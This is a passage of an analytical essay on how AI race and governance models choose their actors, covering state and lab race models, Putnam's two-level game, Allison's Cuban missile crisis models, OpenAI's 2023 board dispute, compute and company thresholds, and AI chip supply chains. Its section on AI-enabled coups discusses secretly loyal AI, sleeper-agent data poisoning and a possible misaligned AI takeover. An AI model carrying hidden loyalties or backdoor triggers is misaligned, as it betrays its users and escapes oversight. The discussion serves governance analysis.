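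That condition looks easy to meet only if we assume each government can hold back everyone in its country. Suppose instead that the rival country has five labs, any of which could start the race, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is about 8 per cent, which is below 1 in 9.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that ASI needs so many resources that only states in control of labs, data centres and chip factories could build it. If they are right, treating each state as one actor is reasonable. But several American companies are already trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

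Katzke and Futerman also consider actors inside the state at one point. They warn that the few people who controlled ASI would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it won the race. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but it may not restrain leaders who expect to be in control.

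Whether the two states face a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous they think racing is. A government that expected neither an attack nor a loss of control would instead face Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

### Domestic rules with a foreign rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of racing labs to two countries, but replaces each country's labs with a single AI frontier. The follower starts six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. The follower also accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. As in the lab model, these are scenario assumptions, not estimates.

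Gan tests two rules the leader might impose on itself. A *risk ceiling* slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit, and moves the spare compute into safety research. A *research lag* requires researchers to use AI models that are a fixed number of months old, so the newest models cannot speed up their work. The table shows the probability of catastrophe when the follower keeps racing.

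| Leader's policy | Leader alone | Both countries, if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk that comes from the follower | Both countries, if each is dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Research lag | 68% | 87% | 36 points | 97% |

Both rules reduce the risk if the analysis covers only the leader, but increase it if the analysis includes a racing follower. They slow the leader late in development, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, although the leader stays ahead under both rules. There are then two highly capable programmes instead of one, and the follower's is built with less safety knowledge.

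With the ceiling, the chance that the leader's labs cause the catastrophe falls from 67 to 49 per cent, partly because the follower is now more likely to cause one first. A regulator who watched only the leader's labs would miss this and think that the ceiling was working.

The increase in global risk depends on Gan's strong assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches the final level of capability, for example because the winner uses its AI to neutralise the threat from the other's. Slowing the leader then prolongs the follower's most dangerous period. If each country instead remains dangerous until its own programme finishes, the risk is 99 per cent at full speed, 99 per cent with the ceiling and 97 per cent with the lag, so the rules no longer increase it but barely reduce it.

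Other kinds of restraint do better. If the leader limits capability research to 5 per cent of its compute and raises safety research to 25 per cent, the delay is spread over the whole period. The global risk falls to 41 per cent, or 86 per cent if both countries have to finish. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the risk is 29 per cent, or 94 per cent if both have to finish.

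The leader-alone figures are misleading because the model's scope leaves out the follower, not because it merges actors. Scope also changes the main result of Gan's lab model, in which a common rule for three domestic labs cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. That rule allowed so little research that a racing follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. If the leader has to stay ahead and keeps its safety share at 5 per cent, the best constant research share is 2.5 per cent of compute, and the global risk falls only from 80 to 57 per cent.

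Gan does not solve for the choices of labs and governments together. The ceiling works only if every domestic lab obeys it, and Gan does not examine whether they would. The follower also keeps to a fixed path, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down when their rival does. If a foreign government also slowed down in response, the leader's restraint might reduce global risk after all.

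### A pause as a two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) puts domestic actors back into a model of two states by describing international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I, governments bargain with each other, and at Level II, each government bargains with the people at home whose consent it needs. A country's *win-set* contains all the international agreements that could get this consent, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Consent can take the form of a formal vote, but it can also include the cooperation of anyone who has to carry out the agreement, which for an AI pause would include the labs.

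Suppose the American government could get domestic support for a pause of 6 to 18 months, and the Chinese government for one of 12 to 30 months. They could agree on anything from 12 to 18 months. If American labs then persuaded Congress to reject any pause longer than 10 months, no agreement would be possible, even if both presidents wanted one. A model that treats each state as a single player would leave out the labs' effect on the agreement.

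A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Congress would accept at most 13 months, the American president could credibly refuse a longer pause, and China might settle for 13. But a win-set small enough to help in bargaining may be too small for any deal.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get its own side to keep the promise. Gan models only the voluntary kind. In Gan's example of a mutual pause, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. These payoffs leave out the cost of monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough for deterrence, because the average payoff from cheating is then no higher than the payoff from cooperating.

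This low figure assumes that whoever cheats also suffers the consequences. Suppose instead that a lab could advance without its government's knowledge. Its payoffs would be the same, except that it would still get 2.3 if caught, because most of the harm from a renewed race would fall on others. Cheating would then be worth about 2.9 to the lab, so the lab would cheat. The rival government might restart the race in response, even though the first government had kept its word.

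Domestic politics can also slow a government's response to cheating, which shortens the time a pause is worth maintaining. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. A follower that started at the beginning would need 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that started two years in would need only 5.7. Deterring later violations therefore takes more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. That limit falls to 14.8 months if a government takes an extra month to restart development after discovering a violation, and to 10.9 with two extra months. Gan does not say what would cause the delay, but a dispute between a government and its labs could easily take that long.

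A mutual 24-month pause with continued safety research would cut the global risk from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger, but the risk would still be 79 per cent if both have to finish.

Verification could help at both levels. Gan's example is Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which inspectors count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in audited clusters. These checks are meant to reassure the other country, but they would also show each government what its own labs were doing. Involuntary defection would then be less likely, and a government could more easily prove that a violation was not its own policy.

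### Whether firms or states are racing

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, a race usually developed between technology firms. Races often ended as contests between the national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In many games, however, several teams reached the most advanced level of AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner of the kind Tan's model assumes.

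Firms and states rarely cooperated unless a government stepped in. The facilitators found that nationalisation was easier in China and public–private partnerships were easier in the United States. Even with an agreement, players struggled to trust and often deceived each other.

These patterns suggest that a model of firms may suit the early part of a race, while a model of states may suit the end. But each government in the games is a single player from the start, so the games cannot show whether a real government would act as a single player. The facilitators also noted that China was generally more consistent than the United States, where elections disrupted long-term plans. That difference may reflect how participants imagined China more than how China actually behaves.

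The evidence on China's aims is mixed. Tan describes China and the United States as both accelerating towards AGI. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits the second view because it sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but no date for AGI.

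Some Chinese companies state more ambitious goals than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. This difference makes it risky to infer the government's aims from what Chinese companies say, or the reverse. We also can't tell from public statements what China's leaders want in private or whether they have a secret programme.

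In the RAND model, B would be close to A if China's government could get most of the benefit by adopting AI invented elsewhere. With A at 10, B at 8 and x at 0.2, the government would gain only 0.6 by accelerating, well below a cost of 2. It would have no reason to start a race, although one of its labs might. If American officials treated the lab's ambition as national policy, they could start a race that China's government did not want.

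### How far governments direct the labs

A common defence of two-state models is that governments will take charge as AI becomes more important. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States should reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In response to the objection that companies, not the government, are building such AI, the paper argues that the government might buy the most important capabilities from companies, that it might become more closely involved with them, and that foreign governments might believe it already is.

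Buying AI gives a government some control over how it uses what it buys, but not over how fast the seller builds the next model. The reply about beliefs is more persuasive because it does not require real control. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, a company, as part of American state power. If leaders think of rival countries as single actors, a two-state model may predict their reactions well even if it misdescribes how those countries work. It would be less useful for deciding whether a government could keep a promise of restraint.

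By late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had nationalised its leading labs, but both had ways to influence them. The American government had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. It also restricted exports of advanced chips. The White House Accord added audits and board oversight, both voluntary. In China, rules in force since 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many generative AI services to the public.

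A government that can block exports or a product release cannot necessarily stop a lab from training a more capable model and using it internally. It may not even know how the lab divides its compute between capability and safety. A pause would require control of training, so evidence that a government can keep a product off the market only weakly supports treating the country as one actor.

Nationalisation would go much further. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Putting all development into one project would end the race between domestic labs and give foreign inspectors fewer places to check. But Katzke and Futerman warn that a single project would be easier to destroy in one attack. In the earlier sabotage example, the chance that an attacker stops the country rises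 from 33 to 80 per cent when one project replaces five labs. Modelling the country as one project would then be more accurate, partly because the country had become more vulnerable to sabotage.

Even if a country nationalised its AI programme, it would not remain the same actor over time. Standard models of how states signal their intentions give each state a fixed "type", such as aggressive or restrained. Patell and Guest object that a state's type can change when new people take office or when the same people gain more power. A rival might therefore believe an American president's promise of restraint is sincere and still prepare for a successor who would not keep it.

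## Labs and governments as collections of people

Even a state with a single national AI project would act through agencies and officials who want different things. The best-known study of how this affects decisions is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968). In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. The paper explains the blockade three times, using a different unit of analysis each time.

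### Three explanations of one blockade

In the *rational-actor model*, the unit of analysis is a choice made by the nation as a single actor. The analyst infers a goal that would make the action sensible. On this account, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, was less dangerous than an air strike, and left the next decision to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

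In the *routine model*, the unit is an organisation's output, and organisations mostly do what they have rehearsed. President Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force told him it could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness, and its planners had ruled out a small strike because they classed the missiles as mobile. A week later, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike became an option again. Routine also helps explain when the crisis began. Officials approved a flight over western Cuba ten days before a spy plane photographed the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force spent some of that time arguing about whose pilot should fly the plane.

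In the *bargaining model*, the unit is a political outcome, which may be one that no participant wanted. Kennedy's military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Fidel Castro, while his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared nuclear war. The people Kennedy trusted most formed a coalition for the blockade: his brother Robert, his adviser Theodore Sorensen and McNamara. Allison thinks that if the crisis had come in April 1961, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen joined the inner circle on security, the result would probably have been an air strike.

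The models also make different forecasts. Allison used them to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. The rational actor model predicts surrender once fighting does the country more harm than good, so bombing should bring it closer. The routine model predicts a delay, because armies overstate their performance. It then predicts clumsy peace offers that contradict what the troops are doing. The bargaining model predicts surrender when opponents of the war gain power in the government, which bombing could help or hinder. North Vietnam never surrendered, so the forecasts went untested, but they have different implications for whether to bomb.

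Allison admits that the more detailed routine and bargaining models need far more information about Hanoi than was public, and parts of the account of the blockade are speculative. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein argues that even the revised 1999 book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the models' conceptual problems. A bargaining model is also easy to fit after the event, because some coalition will always have favoured whatever happened.

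### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

According to The Verge (2026), four directors of OpenAI unanimously signed a document on 16 November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit within hours of the announcement, and Altman returned five days after it.

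A rational-actor account starts from OpenAI's stated goal. The board's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Replaces Sam Altman as CEO, Saying New Leadership Needed*, said that OpenAI existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. A company with that goal might well dismiss a leader whom its board could not oversee, and would then take him back only if it learned something new. OpenAI learned that most of its employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft. That is a fact about the people inside the company, so the rational-actor account can explain Altman's return only with help from a model that treats the company as a collection of people.

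The routine model explains why the board was in a weak position. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, testified in 2026 that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. The model would have correctly predicted that OpenAI would launch its next product without consulting the directors, but it would have missed the dismissal, which broke with the board's past behavior.

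Bargaining explains the reversal best. The directors had the legal authority, but Altman's supporters could leave and take much of the company's value with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied computing power, at first said it remained committed to the interim leadership (O'Brien, 2023). It then offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, which made the employees' threat to leave credible.

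OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before voting to remove him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He changed his position because the alternative had become worse, which didn't require him to think any better of Altman.

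Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when Altman returned. The board had a clear procedure, and its unanimity ruled out the discursive dilemma, but it still could not make its decision last. A modeller who asks who decides in a lab therefore also has to ask who can undo the decision.

Much of this evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which witnesses described events from more than two years earlier. Altman denied being dishonest. Allison warned that each participant in a decision knows only a small part of what happened and that memories soon become distorted. His warning applies to everyone who testified.

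### AI-enabled coups

The OpenAI directors failed because they needed the cooperation of hundreds of employees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is concerned with leaders who no longer need such cooperation. It argues that a few people inside a lab or government, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

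A model that treats the government as a single actor cannot represent the risk of a coup, because it has the same single actor before and after. At most, that actor's goals change for no apparent reason.

**AI could replace the people needed to seize power.** Today, anyone trying to seize a government needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plot stays secret is 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 90 per cent.

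One objection is that replacing an army would take years and happen publicly, which would give legislators and courts time to insist on human soldiers in key posts. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden coup, but it is less reassuring if governments automate their forces to keep up with a rival. Another objection is that AI systems could refuse orders too, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to do so. But copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together, so ten thousand AI soldiers might provide only one independent refusal. Whoever controlled the training might also be able to remove the tendency to refuse.

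**AI could be secretly loyal to a few people.** A lab's leaders might build a model that passes every test and serves its official users until the leaders need it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a simpler, already familiar version of this problem, the "sleeper agent" attack. Someone plants malicious material in a model's training data so that a later trigger turns the model against its users.

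A planted trigger is much easier to build than a loyalty that stays hidden through months of varied work. The plotters would also need help from the staff who train and test the model, any of whom could expose them. This protection weakens as AI takes over the staff's work, and a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped to build. Independent audits would help, as long as the plotters did not control what the auditors saw.

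The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power. This might deter a careful plotter, but not one who wrongly believed that the AI was loyal. Everyone else would then face the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup.

**A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI.** Senior staff could use a new model for cyberattacks, weapons design or strategy before anyone outside the lab knew what it could do. If rival labs had AI nearly as good, the authorities could use it to defend themselves, but how much this would help depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly anyone notices an attack. A two-month lead is long enough to prepare a coup that takes six weeks, but not one that takes two years.

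A single national project would end the domestic race, but it would also remove the rivals whose AI could help defeat a coup. A model with one actor per country includes only the first effect, so it makes the case for such a project look stronger than it is.

The argument does not need all three premises. A president who openly replaced soldiers with obedient machines would need no secret loyalties, while a lab executive with no authority over the army probably would. The premise about replacing people matters most, because replacing them removes a check that has protected governments from presidents and executives.

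### Checks inside a lab

Treating a lab as one actor can also make safety look more fragile than it is. In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment. In a real lab, the same prospect might lead a safety team to object, an employee to go to the press or a regulator, or the board to dismiss the chief executive.

How much these checks reduce the risk depends on how they combine. Suppose a chief executive has decided to release a dangerous model. In a single-actor model, the chance of release is 100 per cent. If the safety team, a whistleblower and the board each have an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the release alone, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

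But the checks may stop a release only if every one of them succeeds. Suppose the safety team has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If it does, the warning has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the board, which then has a 70 per cent chance of ordering a halt. The order has a 50 per cent chance of lasting. Multiplying these gives about a 20 per cent chance of stopping the release, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

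By some accounts, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, passed screenshots and other documents to Sutskever, who gave the board a 52-page memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own, The Verge reports. The board acted on the warning, but its decision did not last. Toner also testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien report. The board could not have stopped a launch that it learned about from Twitter.

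This case involves one decision at one company, and the directors were not trying to block a particular model. It is therefore better evidence about a board's power over a popular chief executive than about a safety team's power to delay a release. Successful checks are also harder to observe, because a lab that cancels a dangerous project may never tell anyone.

OpenAI has since given a safety committee the power to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. The internal teams, auditors and board committees that the White House Accord calls for could also act as checks. But if all three rely on information from the same executives, together they may provide little more protection than one of them would alone.

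A model of a lab should probably include these checks without assuming that they work. The OpenAI case gives no basis for a precise success rate, so it is sensible to calculate the result with strong checks and with none, and see whether the policy advice changes.

### Rules for models, companies and uses

Lawmakers face the same choice of unit when they decide what a safety rule covers. A rule can apply to any model above some size, to any company above some size, or to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose.

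California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was a model-based rule. It would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor guide to danger, because a model can also become more capable by using more compute when it answers. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data.

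A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would avoid the problem of measuring compute, but it would give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required developers, distributors and many users of AI to do impact assessments if the AI affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue its wording could have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. Rules about use also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the employer who later uses it can do little about that.

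A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would regulate AI companies. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. The company would answer for all its risky activities, including how it guards technical secrets and screens staff. The law could also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A rule can therefore treat a company as one unit when deciding whether it is covered, and still regulate the people inside it.

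Suppose a lab spends $1.5 billion a year and trains 40 small models, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations for each. No single model is dangerous, but as a team of agents they can carry out serious cyberattacks. Training them took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which is twice the Californian threshold, but each model took only a twentieth of the threshold. A rule applied to each model separately would cover none of them, while the company rule would cover the lab.

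Suppose a start-up spends $300 million and trains one dangerous model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Only the model rule applies. The table also shows how two existing laws would apply to these cases, assuming the large lab has trained no other models and the start-up has little revenue.

| Rule | Large lab with 40 small models | Start-up with one large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model: more than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Covered |
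| Company: more than $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered |
| Use: hiring decisions | Only if someone uses the models for hiring | Only if someone uses the model for hiring |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with lighter duties |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Only if the European Commission designates a model | Covered |

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, combines two units of analysis, the model and the company. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million, it has to publish a safety framework and give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute test, so a rich lab that trains only small models has neither duty. In practice, a lab that rich would probably have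 trained a large model too. Its framework would then have to cover its large models, but not necessarily small models working as a team.

The law also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed signs of a secret loyalty might have to rely on older laws.

The EU AI Act regulates both uses and models. It bans some uses and sets special duties for others, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Each of the 40 small models used half that many. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it or has a comparable impact, but it still assesses models one by one.

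A rule that applies to companies has to pass the splitting test. If the large lab divided itself into two firms that spent $750 million each, neither would reach the $1 billion threshold, although their research would be the same as before. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat formally separate firms as one, for example by asking whether two banks are under common control. An attempt to avoid the rule by splitting would also be easy to spot, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

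A law could apply whenever a model or a company crossed its threshold, which would catch both the large lab and the start-up. It would still miss a small firm that reached a dangerous capability cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules may not be enough if such capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for AI behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help defend against any attacker.

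## Supply tiers and the firms inside them

Every frontier developer needs AI chips, whichever kind of rule it falls under, and nearly all of the most advanced chips pass through the same few factories. An analyst who treats each supply tier as a single unit loses information about who supplies whom and who could step in if a supplier failed. This simplification does not hide rivalries or boardroom disputes, because a tier does not make decisions.

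### From glass cloth to finished chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The base of the package, called the *substrate*, connects the chip to its circuit board. Nittobo, a Japanese company, weaves T-glass, a very thin glass cloth used in the substrate because it hardly expands when heated. Laminate makers such as Resonac combine the cloth with resin to make stiff boards. Substrate makers such as Ibiden and Unimicron then build layers of fine wiring on the boards, with an insulating film between the layers. Ajinomoto has over 95 per cent of the market for this film, according to James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*.

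TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic chips that do the calculations, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chips quickly. In the last stage, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the logic and memory on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts it all on the substrate.

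| Steps back from the finished chip | Part or service | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| 1 | Advanced packaging | TSMC |
| 2 | Logic chips | TSMC |
| 2 | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| 2 | Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron and others |
| 3 | Lithography machines | ASML |
| 3 | Insulating film | Ajinomoto |
| 3 | Laminates | Resonac and others |
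| 4 | Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo and much smaller rivals |

A single box for everything two steps back would contain both substitutes and complements. SK Hynix and Micron are at least partial substitutes, because a designer who cannot get memory from one may get it from the other. Memory and substrates are complements, because every chip needs both.

Merging complementary inputs into one unit hides how fragile their supply is. Suppose there are enough parts for 100 chips, and substrates make up 5 per cent of the tier's value. If the supply of substrates falls by 30 per cent, TSMC can finish only 70 chips, but a model that treats the tier as one unit and adds up its value shows a fall of 1.5 per cent. Merging substitutes can make supply look more fragile than it is. For example, a model that treats memory as a single all-or-nothing unit would show a complete failure if only Micron's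 factories stopped.

### One shock with three outcomes

Both errors can occur in the same model. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 11 firms in five industries. Three of the firms, A, B and C, supply materials to two component makers of equal size, X and Y. A and C each produce a quarter of the materials, and B produces half.

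X buys equally from A and B and sells only to industry 1. Y buys equally from B and C and sells only to industry 5. Industry 1 gets half of its inputs from component makers, and industry 5 gets two-thirds.

Suppose the materials industry loses 25 per cent of its output. In a model that treats each industry as a single unit, the component industry also loses 25 per cent. Industry 1 then loses half of that, or 12.5 per cent, and industry 5 loses two-thirds of it, or 16.7 per cent.

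In a model with separate firms, the result depends on which firm fails. If A fails, X loses half of its inputs and half of its output. Industry 1 relies on X for half of its inputs, so it loses 25 per cent, while industry 5 loses nothing. If C fails, Y's output halves, industry 5 loses 33 per cent and industry 1 loses nothing.

| What happens to the materials industry | Loss in industry 1 | Loss in industry 5 |
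|---|---|---|
| It loses 25%, with firms merged | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Firm A fails | 25% | 0% |
| Firm C fails | 0% | 33% |

If A fails, the merged model shows only half of industry 1's loss, and it shows a loss in industry 5 that does not occur. If C fails, the errors are reversed. The component industry as a whole loses 25 per cent in every case, so an analyst who checked only that industry would think the merged model was accurate.

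Each merged figure is the average of the two firm-level results. That average would suit an insurer who covered many such shocks and thought A and C equally likely to fail, but not a manager in industry 1 deciding how much stock to keep, because neither outcome is a loss of 12.5 per cent. The merged figures would be exactly right if B, which supplies both component makers, lost half its output.

### Merging a whole economy

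Diem and colleagues also measured the error in a real economy. They used tax records to map 1,104,141 supply links among 243,399 Hungarian firms in 2019, and used the fall in each firm's staff between January and May 2020 to estimate how hard the start of the Covid-19 pandemic hit it. In their simulation, shortages spread to customers and lost orders spread to suppliers until output stopped changing. They ran it with separate firms and then with the firms merged into 86 industries.

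The economy lost 11.5 per cent of its output in the model with separate firms and 9.6 per cent in the merged model. Diem and colleagues then created 1,000 variations of the shock that kept the total hit to each industry the same but changed which firms were hit. With separate firms, the losses ranged from 10.5 to 15.3 per cent. The merged model gave 9.6 per cent every time, which underestimated the loss by 19 per cent on average and by 37 per cent in the worst case.

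Errors for single industries were larger. The merged model understated losses by 59.5 per cent for makers of computers, electronics and optical products, the industry closest to AI chips, and overstated them by 150 per cent for businesses that provide support services to finance and insurance.

Much of the error for the whole economy arose because some inputs are essential. A chip factory can operate for a while without consultants but not without silicon. When Diem and colleagues assumed that output falls in proportion to any missing input, the range of losses for the whole economy narrowed to 9.5 to 10.8 per cent. This fits Hannan's finding that consistent aggregation normally requires linear relations. Losses in several industries still varied widely because firms in the same industry have different suppliers and customers. On average, two such firms had only 23.5 per cent of their purchases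 in common, measured by the industries they bought from.

These percentages should not be applied directly to AI chips. The Hungarian records leave out imports and exports, while the chip supply chain crosses borders repeatedly. The records also assign each firm a single product, which may exaggerate the differences between firms.

A firm's size does not reliably predict how much damage its failure would do. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, studied 91,595 Hungarian firms and found that the failure of any one of 32 firms could affect about 23 per cent of national output if nobody replaced it. Some of the 32 were small. About two-thirds of them depended on one another so closely that one failure would bring down the rest, and the others supplied that group.

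### Maps with missing firms and links

A more detailed model raised the estimated risk in the Hungarian results, but Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) find in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* that added detail can also lower it. They had no record of which American firms buy from which, so they generated a plausible network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links from published data on firm sizes and trade between industries. They then simulated shutting down firms one at a time and calculated the fall in national output.

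A single firm's failure did more damage in models that represented the same economy with fewer firms (10,000, 100,000 or 1 million). Each firm in a smaller model stands for a larger share of the economy, so its failure removes more output.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also kept all the firms but deleted every link worth less than 1 per cent of the buyer's spending, which is roughly what happens when a data set records only major suppliers. For the riskiest 0.1 per cent of firms, the average loss from one failure rose from 0.092 to 0.17 per cent of national output. That is a factor of about 1.8, well below the overstatement of "an order of magnitude or more" that they claim for coarse maps in their introduction.

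Small suppliers give a buyer alternatives. Suppose a company spends 50 per cent of its budget with one supplier, 10 per cent with another and 0.8 per cent with each of 50 more. If the largest supplier fails, the company loses half of its inputs. On a map without the 50 small suppliers, the largest accounts for 83 per cent of the remaining spending, so the same failure looks much worse. The map also leaves out 50 firms that might have been able to supply more.

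The two studies disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Diem and colleagues fix the size of the shock, at 25 per cent of an industry in their example, and vary the level of detail at which they trace it. Bhattathiripad and Veetil fix the number of failures at one, so the shock grows when the firms in the network are larger. A planner who asks what happens if a quarter of the memory supply is lost therefore risks the error Diem and colleagues describe, while asking about the loss of one supplier risks the error Bhattathiripad and Veetil describe.

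Merging the three memory makers into one unit keeps all of their capacity in the model but hides which maker supplies which designer. Leaving out Micron removes its capacity from the model, which exaggerates the effect of losing either of the other two. If all three had equal shares, the failure of one would remove a third of supply, but a model with only two makers would show a loss of half.

Dropping small links can also hide fragility. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume in their main version that only about 1 link in 100 is essential, so deleting a link nearly always removes an alternative supplier. But a buyer may pay very little for a material that only one firm can make, and deleting that link would leave the buyer's dependence on that firm off the map.

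How easily buyers can switch suppliers matters more than the small links do. In a version of the model where losing one major supplier could halt a buyer's production, the average loss for the riskiest 0.1 per cent of American firms was 1.3 per cent of national output, 14 times the figure in the main version. AI chips are probably closer to this version in the short run, because a designer cannot quickly replace TSMC.

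Bhattathiripad and Veetil's evidence comes from a generated network. Their Japanese version matches the real one in how unevenly customers are spread across firms, but not in how often firms trade in clusters. A test against real data still supports their main point. In *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2024) compared Ecuador's actual network with reconstructions from four methods. The methods that used less information about each firm overstated both the number of very risky firms and the damage each could do.

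### Bottlenecks that move

The weakest part of the AI chip supply chain has changed within a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of three components goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Share used by the four designers | How tight supply was |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Nearly all in late 2024 and early 2025, then 80–85% | Main bottleneck until early 2025 |
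| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 | Main bottleneck from 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Leading-edge logic | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Less tight, but likely to become tighter |

An analyst who modeled chip production as a single unit would have seen a shortage in both 2024 and late 2025, but would have missed that new packaging lines would raise output in 2024 and do little in late 2025, when memory was scarce. Even a single firm can be too coarse a unit. TSMC both makes and packages logic chips, and packaging was the tighter constraint.

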